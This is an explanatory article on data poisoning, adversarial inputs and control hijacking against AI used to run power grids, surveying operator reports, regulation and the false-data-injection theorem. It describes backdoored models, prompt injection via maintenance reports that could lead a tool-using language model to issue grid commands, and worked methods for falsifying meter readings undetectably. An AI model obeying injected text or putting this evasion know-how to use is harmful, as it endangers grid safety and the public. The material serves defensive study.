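# Data poisoning, adversarial examples and control-interface hijacking against AI in power system operation

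## How AI is used to run a grid, and three ways to attack it

Data poisoning, adversarial examples and control-interface hijacking are ways to attack the AI that electricity companies use to run power grids. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the model behaves wrongly. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make an already trained model give a wrong output. Control-interface hijacking means gaining the ability to issue or alter commands to equipment, for instance by taking over an operator's screen, a login, a vendor's remote platform or an AI agent's tools. Research on poisoning and adversarial examples grew out of work on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, while hijacking comes from the older practice of computer intrusion. In a grid, any of these attacks can have physical effects, such as a damaging voltage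 or a loss of supply.

### The control loop

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops. Too much generation raises the frequency. A large enough deviation makes protective devices disconnect generators or customers. Operators also have to limit the power each line carries, because current heats the line, and keep the voltage at every point within a band around its nominal value. Most also keep enough margin to survive the sudden loss of any single line or generator.

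To stay within these limits, operators work in a continuous loop. Sensors in substations measure voltages, currents, power flows and switch positions. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries these measurements to the control room and carries commands back. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois say that readings are taken about every five seconds, contain errors and do not all refer to the same instant. Every five to ten minutes, a program therefore performs state estimation, which infers the voltages and flows across the whole network from these incomplete, noisy measurements. *Under surveillance* (ABB Review, 2008) explains that the estimator compares the readings with a network model, identifies likely errors and fills in values where there are no sensors. It does this partly through bad-data detection, which applies statistical tests to the residuals (the differences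 between each measurement and the value implied by the estimated state). Carefully coordinated false measurements can pass these tests.

The estimate feeds further calculations, including one that simulates the failure of individual lines and generators. US operators must complete such a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, according to PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory. An operator or an automatic program then opens a switch or changes a set-point, the target value a device must hold. The equipment responds, the power flows change, and the sensors measure the new values.

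Some AI models in this loop use the estimated state as input, but others use raw measurements or data from an outside weather service, and those inputs may never have gone through bad-data detection.

### Four roles, and the harm each can do

How much damage a wrong output does depends largely on what can catch or absorb the error before it affects the equipment. In *forecasting*, a model predicts demand, prices, or wind and solar output hours or days ahead. According to *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on grid models by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), overestimating demand leads operators to start generators they do not need or draw down storage, while underestimating it may force them to disconnect customers. Reserves absorb ordinary forecast errors and operators can correct course as the hour approaches, so a bad forecast usually costs money before it threatens supply. An attack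 would be most effective on a day when reserves are low.

In *detection*, a model judges whether the network is secure, whether a fault has occurred or whether someone has broken in. A missed detection does harm indirectly, because operators get no warning of a problem when they need one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies for owners of industrial control systems, warns that false alarms also do harm because they distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

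In *advice*, a model recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Large language models, which generate text in response to written requests, are mostly used this way. The person is a safeguard only if they have independent grounds for refusing, and CISA points out that heavy reliance on AI erodes the manual skills and alertness needed to refuse.

In *direct control*, the model issues the set-point itself. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of power engineers, lists the consequences of an attack as wrong generation schedules in forecasting, wrong recommendations in advice, and unsafe or destabilising actions in direct control. Xie observes in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a single-author preprint, that a controller's actions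 change the physical grid and therefore the data it receives next, so one error can contribute to another. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation. How far operators have gone beyond forecasting and advice is a separate empirical question.

### Where each attack enters

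An attacker can poison a model's training data before the model goes into service, or later, when engineers retrain it on newer records. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. One type plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoor attack requires access to the training data and then to the live input that carries the trigger. Poisoning without a trigger requires access only to the training data, and months may pass between the tampering and the harm.

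An adversarial example enters at run time, on the measurement side. Agah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)

where *x* is the true input, *y* the correct output, *θ* the parameters that the model has learned and *L* the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The attacker searches for the change *δ* that makes the output as wrong as possible while keeping *δ* small enough to escape bad-data detection. During such an attack *θ* stays fixed. In poisoning the attacker alters the data that determine *θ*, so the model itself comes out different and can go wrong on perfectly true inputs.

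In image recognition, a "small" change is one that a person looking at the picture would not notice. Nobody looks at grid measurements in that way, but the readings must be consistent with one another under the laws of electricity, and a change that suits the attacker's purpose may break that consistency. Zografopoulos and colleagues therefore caution against carrying results over from images to grids.

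In control-interface hijacking, the attacker sends a different command in place of the model's, or uses the controls as an operator would. This can work even if the model was trained on clean data and received accurate measurements.

### One feeder, three attacks

A feeder is a local line that supplies homes and businesses from a substation. Where many roofs have solar panels, power flows backwards along the feeder at midday when it is sunny and demand is low, and the voltage rises towards the far end. Some companies therefore use a central controller to limit solar output. *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, in which measurements go from the feeder through a server into SCADA and past a firewall to the controller. The controller computes set-points and sends them back to the inverters, the devices that connect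 panels and batteries to the grid.

Some invented numbers make the comparison easier. Suppose each megawatt the feeder exports raises the voltage at its far end by 2 per cent, and the permitted ceiling is 5 per cent above nominal. The panels could produce 4 megawatts, and customers are using 1. Without a limit, the feeder would export 3 megawatts and the voltage would be 6 per cent above nominal. The only meter at the far end reports once a day, so the controller has learned from past records to predict the voltage there from live readings of sunshine, demand and voltage nearer the substation. When it works properly, it predicts the 6 per cent rise and caps solar output at 3 megawatts, which cuts exports to 2 megawatts and the rise to 4 per cent.

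An attacker who can reach the archive lowers the far-end voltages recorded for sunny hours with little demand. The controller, trained on this archive, learns that each megawatt of exports raises the voltage by only 1.5 per cent. On the day the harm occurs, it receives correct readings but predicts a rise of 4.5 per cent, so it does not cap exports.

Another attacker slightly alters several live readings at once, without changing the archive. Each change is within its sensor's usual error, but the attacker chooses the combination to which the learned prediction is most sensitive. Together the changes lower the prediction below 5 per cent, so the controller again imposes no cap.

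An attacker with a stolen login to the inverter vendor's platform can bypass the model. When the controller predicts 6 per cent and orders the cap, the attacker cancels the cap.

In every case the far-end meter shows the same 6 per cent the next day. Investigators would have to tell the cases apart from other records:

| Attack | Live readings | Controller's output when engineers re-run it on true readings | Commands that reached the inverters |
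|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | True | Wrong: no cap | Same as the controller issued |
| Adversarial example | Slightly false | Right: cap of 3 megawatts | Same as the controller issued |
| Control-interface hijacking | True | Right: cap of 3 megawatts | Different from what the controller issued |

These comparisons require records, including independent readings and the commands as sent and as received. A backdoor would make the re-run unreliable, because the model gives the right answer whenever the trigger is absent. A hijacked command may also have a valid format and valid credentials. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that the anomaly then appears only as a mismatch between the command and the physical response. A faulty meter or a mistyped setting can produce a similar mismatch. NERC (2021), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, refers to 521 events that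 companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. These events affected energy management systems, the control-room software that supports operators and lets them control devices remotely. Because ordinary problems like these occur, an odd reading does not immediately suggest an attacker.

An automatic check at the inverter could catch the cancelled cap. Abdeen and colleagues study a detector that predicts the command from local conditions and raises an alarm when the received command differs from that prediction by more than a threshold. But the detector learns from historical commands, which an attacker can poison. In their simulation of a small test feeder, a detector trained with ordinary least squares performed worse as the alterations to its training records grew larger. The experiment targeted the detector, so it does not measure how easily someone could corrupt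 the controller.

### Where the categories blur

False data injection, the falsifying of measurements sent to the grid operator, can fit more than one of these definitions. A false voltage reading can mislead a running model. If SCADA stores the reading and engineers later retrain the model on the stored data, the reading also poisons the training data, possibly without the attacker having planned it. At run time, false data injection is a broader category than adversarial examples. A crude false reading would defeat a simple fixed rule as easily as a neural network, whereas an adversarial example exploits the particular way a trained model responds to its inputs.

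Prompt injection enters on the measurement side, through a model's input, but can lead to misuse of control on the command side. An attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, such as a maintenance report, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The result is bad advice if the model only summarises reports, but if it can operate tools, it may issue a command that the attacker never had the credentials to send.

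An intruder can also alter a trained model directly. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018), an early paper on adversarial inputs in this field, mentions that an attacker could break into the operation room and change the model's weights. NIST classes control over a model's parameters as model poisoning, but leaves attacks on the platform that hosts the model to ordinary cybersecurity. This separation is a problem because an attacker on a real grid may well need a conventional break-in before they can attack the model, and studies of the model often assume the break-in has already succeeded.

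### What the attacker knows and can reach

Two questions therefore apply to every study: what did the researchers assume that the attacker knew, and what did they let the attacker touch?

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. NIST justifies testing against such attacks as a way to examine the worst case. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker may build a substitute model from similar data and look for inputs that fool it, since these may also fool the target, or may query the target directly and learn from its outputs. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. That figure applies to models that anyone can query, such as cloud services. A model inside a control room is not open to queries in this way, and the attacker's trial measurements would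 be recorded in the logs.

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) distinguishes an attacker's knowledge of the model from knowledge of the power system. It finds that most existing studies assume the attacker has complete information about the network and the model's inputs. An attack described as "black-box" in this literature can therefore still require accurate knowledge of the grid. Definitions also vary. Agah and colleagues use "white box" for an attacker who knows the data set, whether or not the attacker knows the model.

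Access matters at least as much. A public weather feed, a household meter, a substation's communication link and the training archive differ greatly in how hard they are to alter. An attacker who can already command the inverters also gains little from deceiving the controller, except perhaps concealment. Attackers in other fields have preferred simple methods. In a study cited by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful cases from a commercial detector of phishing web pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

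The evidence on grids comes in four kinds. Reports by operators and government agencies describe what AI does in control rooms today and which dangers worry the people responsible, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed. Theory shows which false measurements can escape detection under stated assumptions. Simulation experiments measure how badly a given model fails on a given test network when the attacker is assumed to have certain knowledge and access, but not how likely anyone is to obtain either. Recorded incidents, such as the attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016, show what attackers have done to working equipment. Hijacking is overrepresented in these records because an opened breaker is obvious within minutes, whereas a poisoned model may be mistaken for an inaccurate one.

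## What operators and government agencies report about AI in control rooms

Grid operators that have published accounts of how they use AI mainly use it to forecast and to sort information, and they leave the resulting decisions to people. The most detailed accounts come from organisations that run high-voltage networks and wholesale electricity markets in the United States. These accounts contain much less about local networks, where a controller like the one in the feeder example would work.

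### Functions in use, on trial and under study

ERCOT runs the grid that carries about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which can cut their demand at short notice. The tools update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the predictions of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in a web tool for analysing market problems, so a bad forecast affects the grid only if someone acts on it. Averaging reduces the errors of single models, but it would not remove an error that all seven had learned from the same corrupted records.

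ERCOT is also developing a model to find errors in market prices. A program called security-constrained economic dispatch repeatedly calculates how much each generator should produce, and its results set the price of power. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies to wrong input data for this program. It currently looks for them with fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT does not mention attackers, but the delay gives some idea of how long deliberately falsified data might go undetected. If the model replacing these rules is trained on past records, it may learn to treat undetected errors as normal. ERCOT lists market anomaly detection among the techniques it has "already deployed", but the tool it describes in detail is still in development.

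Most of the other uses ERCOT discusses are only ideas, and it calls its estimates of their benefit and effort preliminary. Two of them would bring AI closer to control. Machine learning might speed up optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within network limits. This calculation takes so long when it must also allow for equipment failures that ERCOT restricts the scope of its real-time studies. ERCOT also suggests that large language models could interpret measurements during an emergency and recommend actions such as disconnecting customers, but it notes that these models were trained on little specialist data, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles.

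PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has reported more of its failures. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well. Volunteers had built it alongside their normal jobs, and PJM ended the project because nobody had time to maintain it. Another model processed outage tickets to identify when new equipment was about to go live. Each company's tickets needed different text preparation, so PJM left the task to human judgement.

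The PJM study closest to control dealt with load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to protect the rest of the grid. During a storm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to shed load before any further equipment failed, because it feared cascading outages. PJM's tools and procedures suit a single possible failure that breaches a single limit, but this event involved 16 transmission outages, ten possible further failures and several limits at once. PJM engineers later proposed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest alternative sets of feeders. Their tests succeeded, but participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it. This would be hard to do well, because the operator would have little time and the ordinary tools were not made for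 such a case.

A working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants, including 58 system operators, from 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023. Its technical brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on five uses selected for their maturity and the interest they attracted: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment visually, and relieving congested lines. CIGRE writes that all five "are or can be" part of an operator's workflow, wording that does not distinguish tools already in use from proposals. The survey took place just as ChatGPT appeared, too early to capture much use of language models.

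California's grid operator, CAISO, began piloting generative AI in its control room in 2025, starting with outage management, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes the tool, which the software company OATI sells, as a co-pilot that makes advisory suggestions while operators make the final decision. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at a 2026 engineering conference, calls CAISO's work "real deployment experience". The trial may therefore have become routine use, though OATI has a commercial reason to describe it that way.

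Two other tools from 2026 would also assist operators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's alarm assistant, which runs on the operator's own premises. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes a vendor's AI agent that starts network studies and briefs operators on the results. The agent works through the software that distribution companies use to manage their networks. Such software can often operate switches too, so it matters a great deal whether the agent is permitted to do more than run studies.

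| Function | Operator or setting | Status | Who approves the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads | ERCOT | In service | Staff decide how to use the forecast |
| Detection of price anomalies | ERCOT | In development; fixed rules in use | Market staff investigate |
| Faster optimal power flow | ERCOT | Idea | Not specified |
| Language-model advice in emergencies | ERCOT | Idea | Operators would receive recommendations |
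| Forecast of exchanges with neighbouring grids | PJM | Tested and dropped | No direct action |
| Identification of equipment about to go live | PJM | Tested and dropped | Staff make the judgement |
| Choice of feeders for load shedding | PJM | Tested in a study | An operator would verify the plan |
| Search of manuals and market rules by chatbot | PJM | Pilot | No grid action |
| Outage-management assistant | CAISO | Pilot from 2025 | Operators |
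| Agent that runs network studies | Distribution utilities | Vendor's case, 2026 | Operators receive a briefing |
| Anomaly detection and load balancing in local controllers | Industrial sites generally | In some devices | Not specified; these controllers regulate automatically |

The last row comes from CISA, which reports that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Of all these organisations' accounts, this comes closest to describing AI that acts without an operator's approval, but CISA is writing about industry in general and names no electricity company. It also notes that vendors increasingly build AI into their equipment, including models that predict how grid frequency will change, and that some of these devices need an internet connection. An owner could therefore acquire AI by replacing a device,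 and an inventory based on operators' own AI projects would miss it.

Broader claims about autonomous control are hard to use as evidence. Xie writes that reinforcement-learning agents "now regulate frequency and voltage in real time" but doesn't name a grid where they do so, and elsewhere in the same review finds that studies still rely heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy's summary, describes adoption in real-time autonomous control as limited, which suggests there is some. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that the large system operators described here keep a person between the model and the grid, and that nobody has published a comparable account of the equipment at the grid's edges.

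### How operators and agencies describe the attacks

Walter and colleagues at PJM warn briefly of two of the three attacks: data poisoning, and intruders who get past a weak password and degrade a model's performance. Oddly, they list poisoning as a business risk, alongside poor explainability and accidental bias, but put weak passwords under cybersecurity. A company that divided the work this way might leave poisoning to its data scientists, while its security team held the logs of who had changed a record.

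Neither warning rests on an experiment or an incident at PJM, but PJM does have operating data on ordinary model decay. Weekday peak demand in its area fell by 10.4 per cent on average between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used electricity, and relationships learned from earlier years stopped holding. Walter and colleagues add that such decay can be gradual, so staff struggle to decide when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Slow poisoning would produce the same symptoms. Retraining on recent records, the usual remedy for decay, would make matters worse if the attacker had altered those records.

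ERCOT also notes that a neglected set of records can become sensitive once a model uses it to support critical operating decisions, and may then need stronger protection and a backup. ERCOT's archives hold meter readings, SCADA measurements, and data from vendors and market participants, so some of the potential training data comes from companies with money at stake in the market. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and dispersed. The gaps and inconsistencies would make a false record harder to spot.

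The US Department of Energy (DOE) made an early attempt to put such concerns in order. In April of that year, DOE (2024) released a summary report on the benefits and risks of AI for critical energy infrastructure, which sorts the risks into four categories:

- unintentional failures, as when a model meets conditions outside its training data;
- adversarial attacks against AI, which include both poisoning and altered inputs;
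- hostile uses of AI, such as help with planning or carrying out an attack;
- compromise of the AI software supply chain.

This scheme has no separate category for control-interface hijacking. It would cover a stolen login only if the attacker had used AI or got in through AI software.

The DOE report was part of a wider exercise under a presidential order, in which agencies submitted risk assessments for each sector of critical infrastructure. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that none of the assessments fully addressed the six activities GAO considers the foundation of effective risk assessment. In particular, none fully measured the level of risk by combining the size of the possible harm with its probability. The energy assessment therefore identifies plausible dangers without showing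 which are likely, and its four categories should not be read as a ranking.

President Trump revoked the order, including its requirement for annual reports, in January 2025. DOE has since set up a research programme, described in its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. One of the programme's three parts aims to harden the AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems, and another covers methods for stress-testing defences against AI-enabled attacks. The programme might produce the measurements that the 2024 assessment lacked, but its description only sets out aims and does not revise the assessment.

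Some of the concern about human oversight comes from outside the power sector. CIGRE introduces the danger of over-reliance by citing the World Economic Forum's worries about financial markets, where AI is already widespread. The analogy is reasonable, because people in both settings may stop understanding a process they no longer perform, but it cannot show how often a grid operator would accept a bad recommendation. Measuring that would require testing operators at realistic consoles, including with wrong recommendations.

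### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partner agencies give owners the most specific advice, organised under four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second principle, owners should first ask whether an established technology would meet the need. If a simpler method can make a forecast well enough, using it avoids giving attackers another target.

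CISA asks owners to know where they store training data, who can view or modify them, and how vendors use them. It mentions both deliberate and accidental poisoning. It also notes that an intruder can use the large central archives favoured in machine learning to plan an attack with a more precise physical effect. CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back into the network. This limits the routes an attacker could use to enter and is a strong defence against hijacking through a forecasting model. It does not stop false readings from being sent out with the true ones, and a model that issues set-points still needs some path back into the network.

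CISA says that recommendations from a passive AI system can go through the owner's existing process for approving changes. It advises more caution with active systems, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggests safety thresholds, alternative sensors and set points at which a person must intervene. It recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. This would help in the feeder example, as long as the second reading did not travel through the same compromised server. It also advises owners to log a model's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine, which would help investigators tell a model's command from an intruder's.

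The guidance also asks owners to find out how many false alarms a system raises relative to the number of real events. Suppose a detector checks a substation every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of those checks. That is about 105 false alarms a year. If it also catches the year's only real attack, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are genuine. Operators who learn to dismiss the alarms would usually be right, but the habit would help an attacker.

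For a failsafe to work, owners should decide in advance which performance and safety thresholds will trigger it, and how they would bypass or replace the model. An accuracy threshold works if engineers can soon compare predictions with true outcomes, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. A limit on the physical result, such as a maximum voltage that a separate device enforces, does not depend on recognising the attack.

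CISA is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It reasons that the models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information, so the advice applies even without an attack. CISA lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI. It says language models typically belong in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the control network. The assistants on trial at CAISO and elsewhere are closer to operations than that, but an advisory role still fits the guidance as long as people make the safety decisions.

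These recommendations draw on expert judgement and long experience of industrial security, but on little testing of AI in grids. The only worked example is a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures. CISA leaves open whether methods for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial control. The advice on access and separated networks has the firmest basis, because it addresses intrusions that have already happened to control systems. CISA tells owners to include poisoning and adversarial inputs in threat models and to test for them, but it does not specify how resistant a model should be.

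### What binds operators

The joint guidance is voluntary. In North America, the main mandatory rules are NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which apply to the high-voltage grid. They require companies to control physical and electronic access to important systems, install security patches, record configuration changes and manage risks from suppliers. These duties are directly relevant to stopping an intruder from taking over a control-room screen.

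The standards give much less protection to a model's training data and inputs. Their central category covers equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A week-ahead forecasting model, or the archive that trains it, may fall outside that category unless it shares a protected network with equipment inside it. One standard protects real-time data on their way between control centres, which makes tampering in transit harder but does not stop readings that were already false when they left the substation. No CIP standard specifically requires an operator to search training data for poisoning or to test a model on adversarial inputs. The standards do not cover rooftop inverters or most local feeders.

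The rules also affect where models run. ERCOT reports that CIP compliance limits its use of cloud services, and that some definitions may need revision before cloud computing can properly accommodate protected equipment. Running a model on the operator's own machines removes some ways of reaching it remotely, but it means less computing power or higher costs, and the training data may still come from outside.

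Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The systems must also resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their use or outputs. The article sets no numerical standard, and it would not by itself protect a vendor's inverter platform from an attacker with a stolen login.

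These duties do not yet apply to electricity. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Even then, much of the AI in the table above may escape Article 15. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which the Act's preamble describes as a system that directly protects infrastructure, people or property. A model that triggers load shedding to prevent a collapse might qualify, but a price-anomaly detector probably would not. A learned intrusion detector could also fall outside the rule, even though attackers have an obvious reason to deceive it, because the preamble excludes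 components intended solely for cybersecurity. The main duty falls on the provider that develops the system or puts its name on it. A grid company that buys a model has lighter obligations, such as human oversight and monitoring, and would have to use its contract to learn what the vendor had tested. Xie adds that the Act and similar frameworks are too general for a grid, where someone may have to validate a decision within milliseconds or minutes.

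## Theory: why false measurements can pass a grid's own checks

The joint guidance's advice to check a model's output against other evidence works only if that evidence is sound. In a transmission control room, much of it comes from state estimation and its residual tests, which are designed to catch faulty meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves that an attacker who knows the network model and controls enough meters can falsify the estimate without changing the test results.

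### From readings to an estimate

The proof uses a simplified description of the grid called the DC power flow model. Despite its name, it describes an alternating-current grid. It assumes that the voltage has its nominal size at every bus (a junction where lines, generators and customers connect), and considers only the voltage's phase angle, which measures how far its oscillation is ahead of or behind the oscillation at a chosen reference bus. The power flowing from bus *i* to bus *j* is then

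flow = (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) / reactance of the line

where *θ* is the angle in radians and reactance measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current.

Let *x* be the list of *n* unknown angles and *z* the list of *m* meter readings. The two are related by

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *e* contains the meter errors. The matrix *H* has one row for each reading, and the row shows how that reading depends on the angles. Its entries follow from the reactances and from which lines are in service. A grid normally has more readings than unknown angles, and because the readings contain errors, no set of angles fits them all. The estimator therefore chooses the angles that minimise the sum of the squared differences, giving more weight to accurate meters:

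*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

Here *W* is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1/*σ*ᵢ², where *σ*ᵢ is the typical error of meter *i*. The residual is *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, each scaled by its meter's typical error. *PowerFDNet* (2022), a paper on attack detection, writes the sum as

*J* = Σ (*r*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ)²

If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, *J* follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1 per cent, and sets the threshold at the value that *J* would exceed at that rate through ordinary meter error.

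An alarm from this test does not identify the bad meter. To find it, engineers have long divided each residual by its expected spread, removed the reading with the largest result, and repeated the estimate until it passes. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in an expanded journal version of their paper, explain that this works well when errors are unrelated. When several errors are correlated, the largest residual can belong to a good meter. Engineers developed more elaborate methods for such cases, but these still rely on a large residual to show that something is wrong.

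### A three-bus example

A simple example network has three buses joined by three identical lines, each with a reactance of 1 per unit. Per-unit values are fractions of a chosen base, so if the base is 100 megawatts, a flow of 0.10 means 10 megawatts. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero. Each line has one meter, and the true flows are 0.10 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.20 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 0.10 from bus 2 to bus 3. Bus 3 receives 0.30 in total, which is its load.

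With three readings and two unknown angles, the estimator has only one consistency check. Since the lines are identical, the flow on line 1–3 must equal the sum of the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3.

If the meter on line 1–3 reads 0.26 instead of 0.20, the readings disagree by 0.06. Least squares spreads the disagreement evenly and estimates the flows at 0.12, 0.24 and 0.12. Each residual has a size of 0.02, so the norm of the residual (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 0.035. If each meter has a typical error of 0.01, *J* is 12. The threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is about 6.6, which corresponds to a norm of about 0.026, so the test raises an alarm. The test cannot identify the wrong meter because all three residuals are equally large. In a network with more meters, it often could.

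### The false data injection theorem

Now let an attacker add a list of false amounts *a* to the readings. The attacker chooses any change *c* in the estimated angles and sets *a* = *Hc*. The new estimate is

*x̂*ₐ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

*r*ₐ = *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*

The attack shifts the estimate by exactly *c* and leaves the residual unchanged. *J* is therefore the same as before the attack, and a stricter threshold would only produce more false alarms. The methods for correlated errors also fail, because they use the same residual.

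In the three-bus network, if *c* lowers the angle at bus 3 by 0.06 and leaves bus 2 unchanged, the attacker has to add 0.06 to the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3. The readings become 0.10, 0.26 and 0.16, which agree with each other perfectly.

| | True readings | One false reading | Two coordinated false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on line 1–2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reading on line 1–3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
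| Reading on line 2–3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Norm of the residual | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Inferred load at bus 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Inferred generation at bus 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Two false readings are harder to detect than one because the test measures only how far the readings are from agreeing with one another. It cannot show which of the many consistent pictures is true. Power engineers already knew of a related weakness, since some errors in the recorded layout of a network also leave no trace in the residual. Liu and colleagues describe their contribution as studying the weakness systematically from an attacker's point of view.

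An attack can still conflict with independent facts about the network, and each such fact limits the attacker's choices. In the last row of the table, bus 2 appears to generate 0.06, so an operator who knows that no generator is connected there would have reason to doubt the readings. The attacker could avoid this by also lowering the angle at bus 2 by 0.03, but would then have to falsify all three meters, and the inferred load at bus 3 would be 0.39 rather than 0.42. The generator at bus 1 would also appear to produce 0.39 instead of its true output of 0.30, so its own meter would have to show 0.39 too.

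An attacker can also exploit the error that the test tolerates. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack and show that the resulting error has an upper limit when the attacker lacks the meters for an exact attack. In the example, someone who controls only the meter on line 1–3 could raise its reading, and therefore the inferred load at bus 3, by about 0.045 before *J* crossed the threshold, if the other readings were exact. With two meters, there is no mathematical limit on the error, although an absurd load would attract attention.

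### What the attacker must know and control

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows *H*, which requires knowing the network's layout and line reactances. The layout changes whenever a company takes equipment out for maintenance or a line fails. Liu and colleagues write that such information is normally available only in the control centre and call it "nontrivial" to obtain.

Later research has weakened this assumption. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) cites work in which an attacker learns enough about *H* from intercepted measurements alone. For a 14-bus test system, this took about 500 to 1,000 sets of measurements, which would take between 40 minutes and three hours to collect at one set every five to ten seconds. That estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that successive readings are independent,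 whereas a real grid changes little in ten seconds. A larger network would probably take longer. But attackers may have plenty of time. Intruders spent months gathering operational details before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, according to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

The attacker must also control enough meters, or some point that the meters' readings pass through. Liu and colleagues prove that an exact attack always exists for someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters. In the three-bus network, any two meters are enough. A 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters and 299 unknown angles requires 824 to guarantee an attack, but in simulations far fewer usually sufficed. With 30 per cent of the meters picked at random, an attack was possible about 60 per cent of the time, and with 40 per cent it was almost always possible.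 In most cases, an attacker who could choose the meters needed only ten to introduce a chosen error into one angle.

The number is so small because changing the angle at one bus affects only nearby meters. The test systems have a meter at each end of every line and another at every bus. The change affects both flow readings on each line that meets the bus, the reading at the bus itself, and the reading at each neighbouring bus. For a bus with three lines, that makes ten readings. One server may collect many of them. Counting meters therefore overstates the difficulty for an attacker who has broken into that server, and understates it for one who would have to enter several guarded substations.

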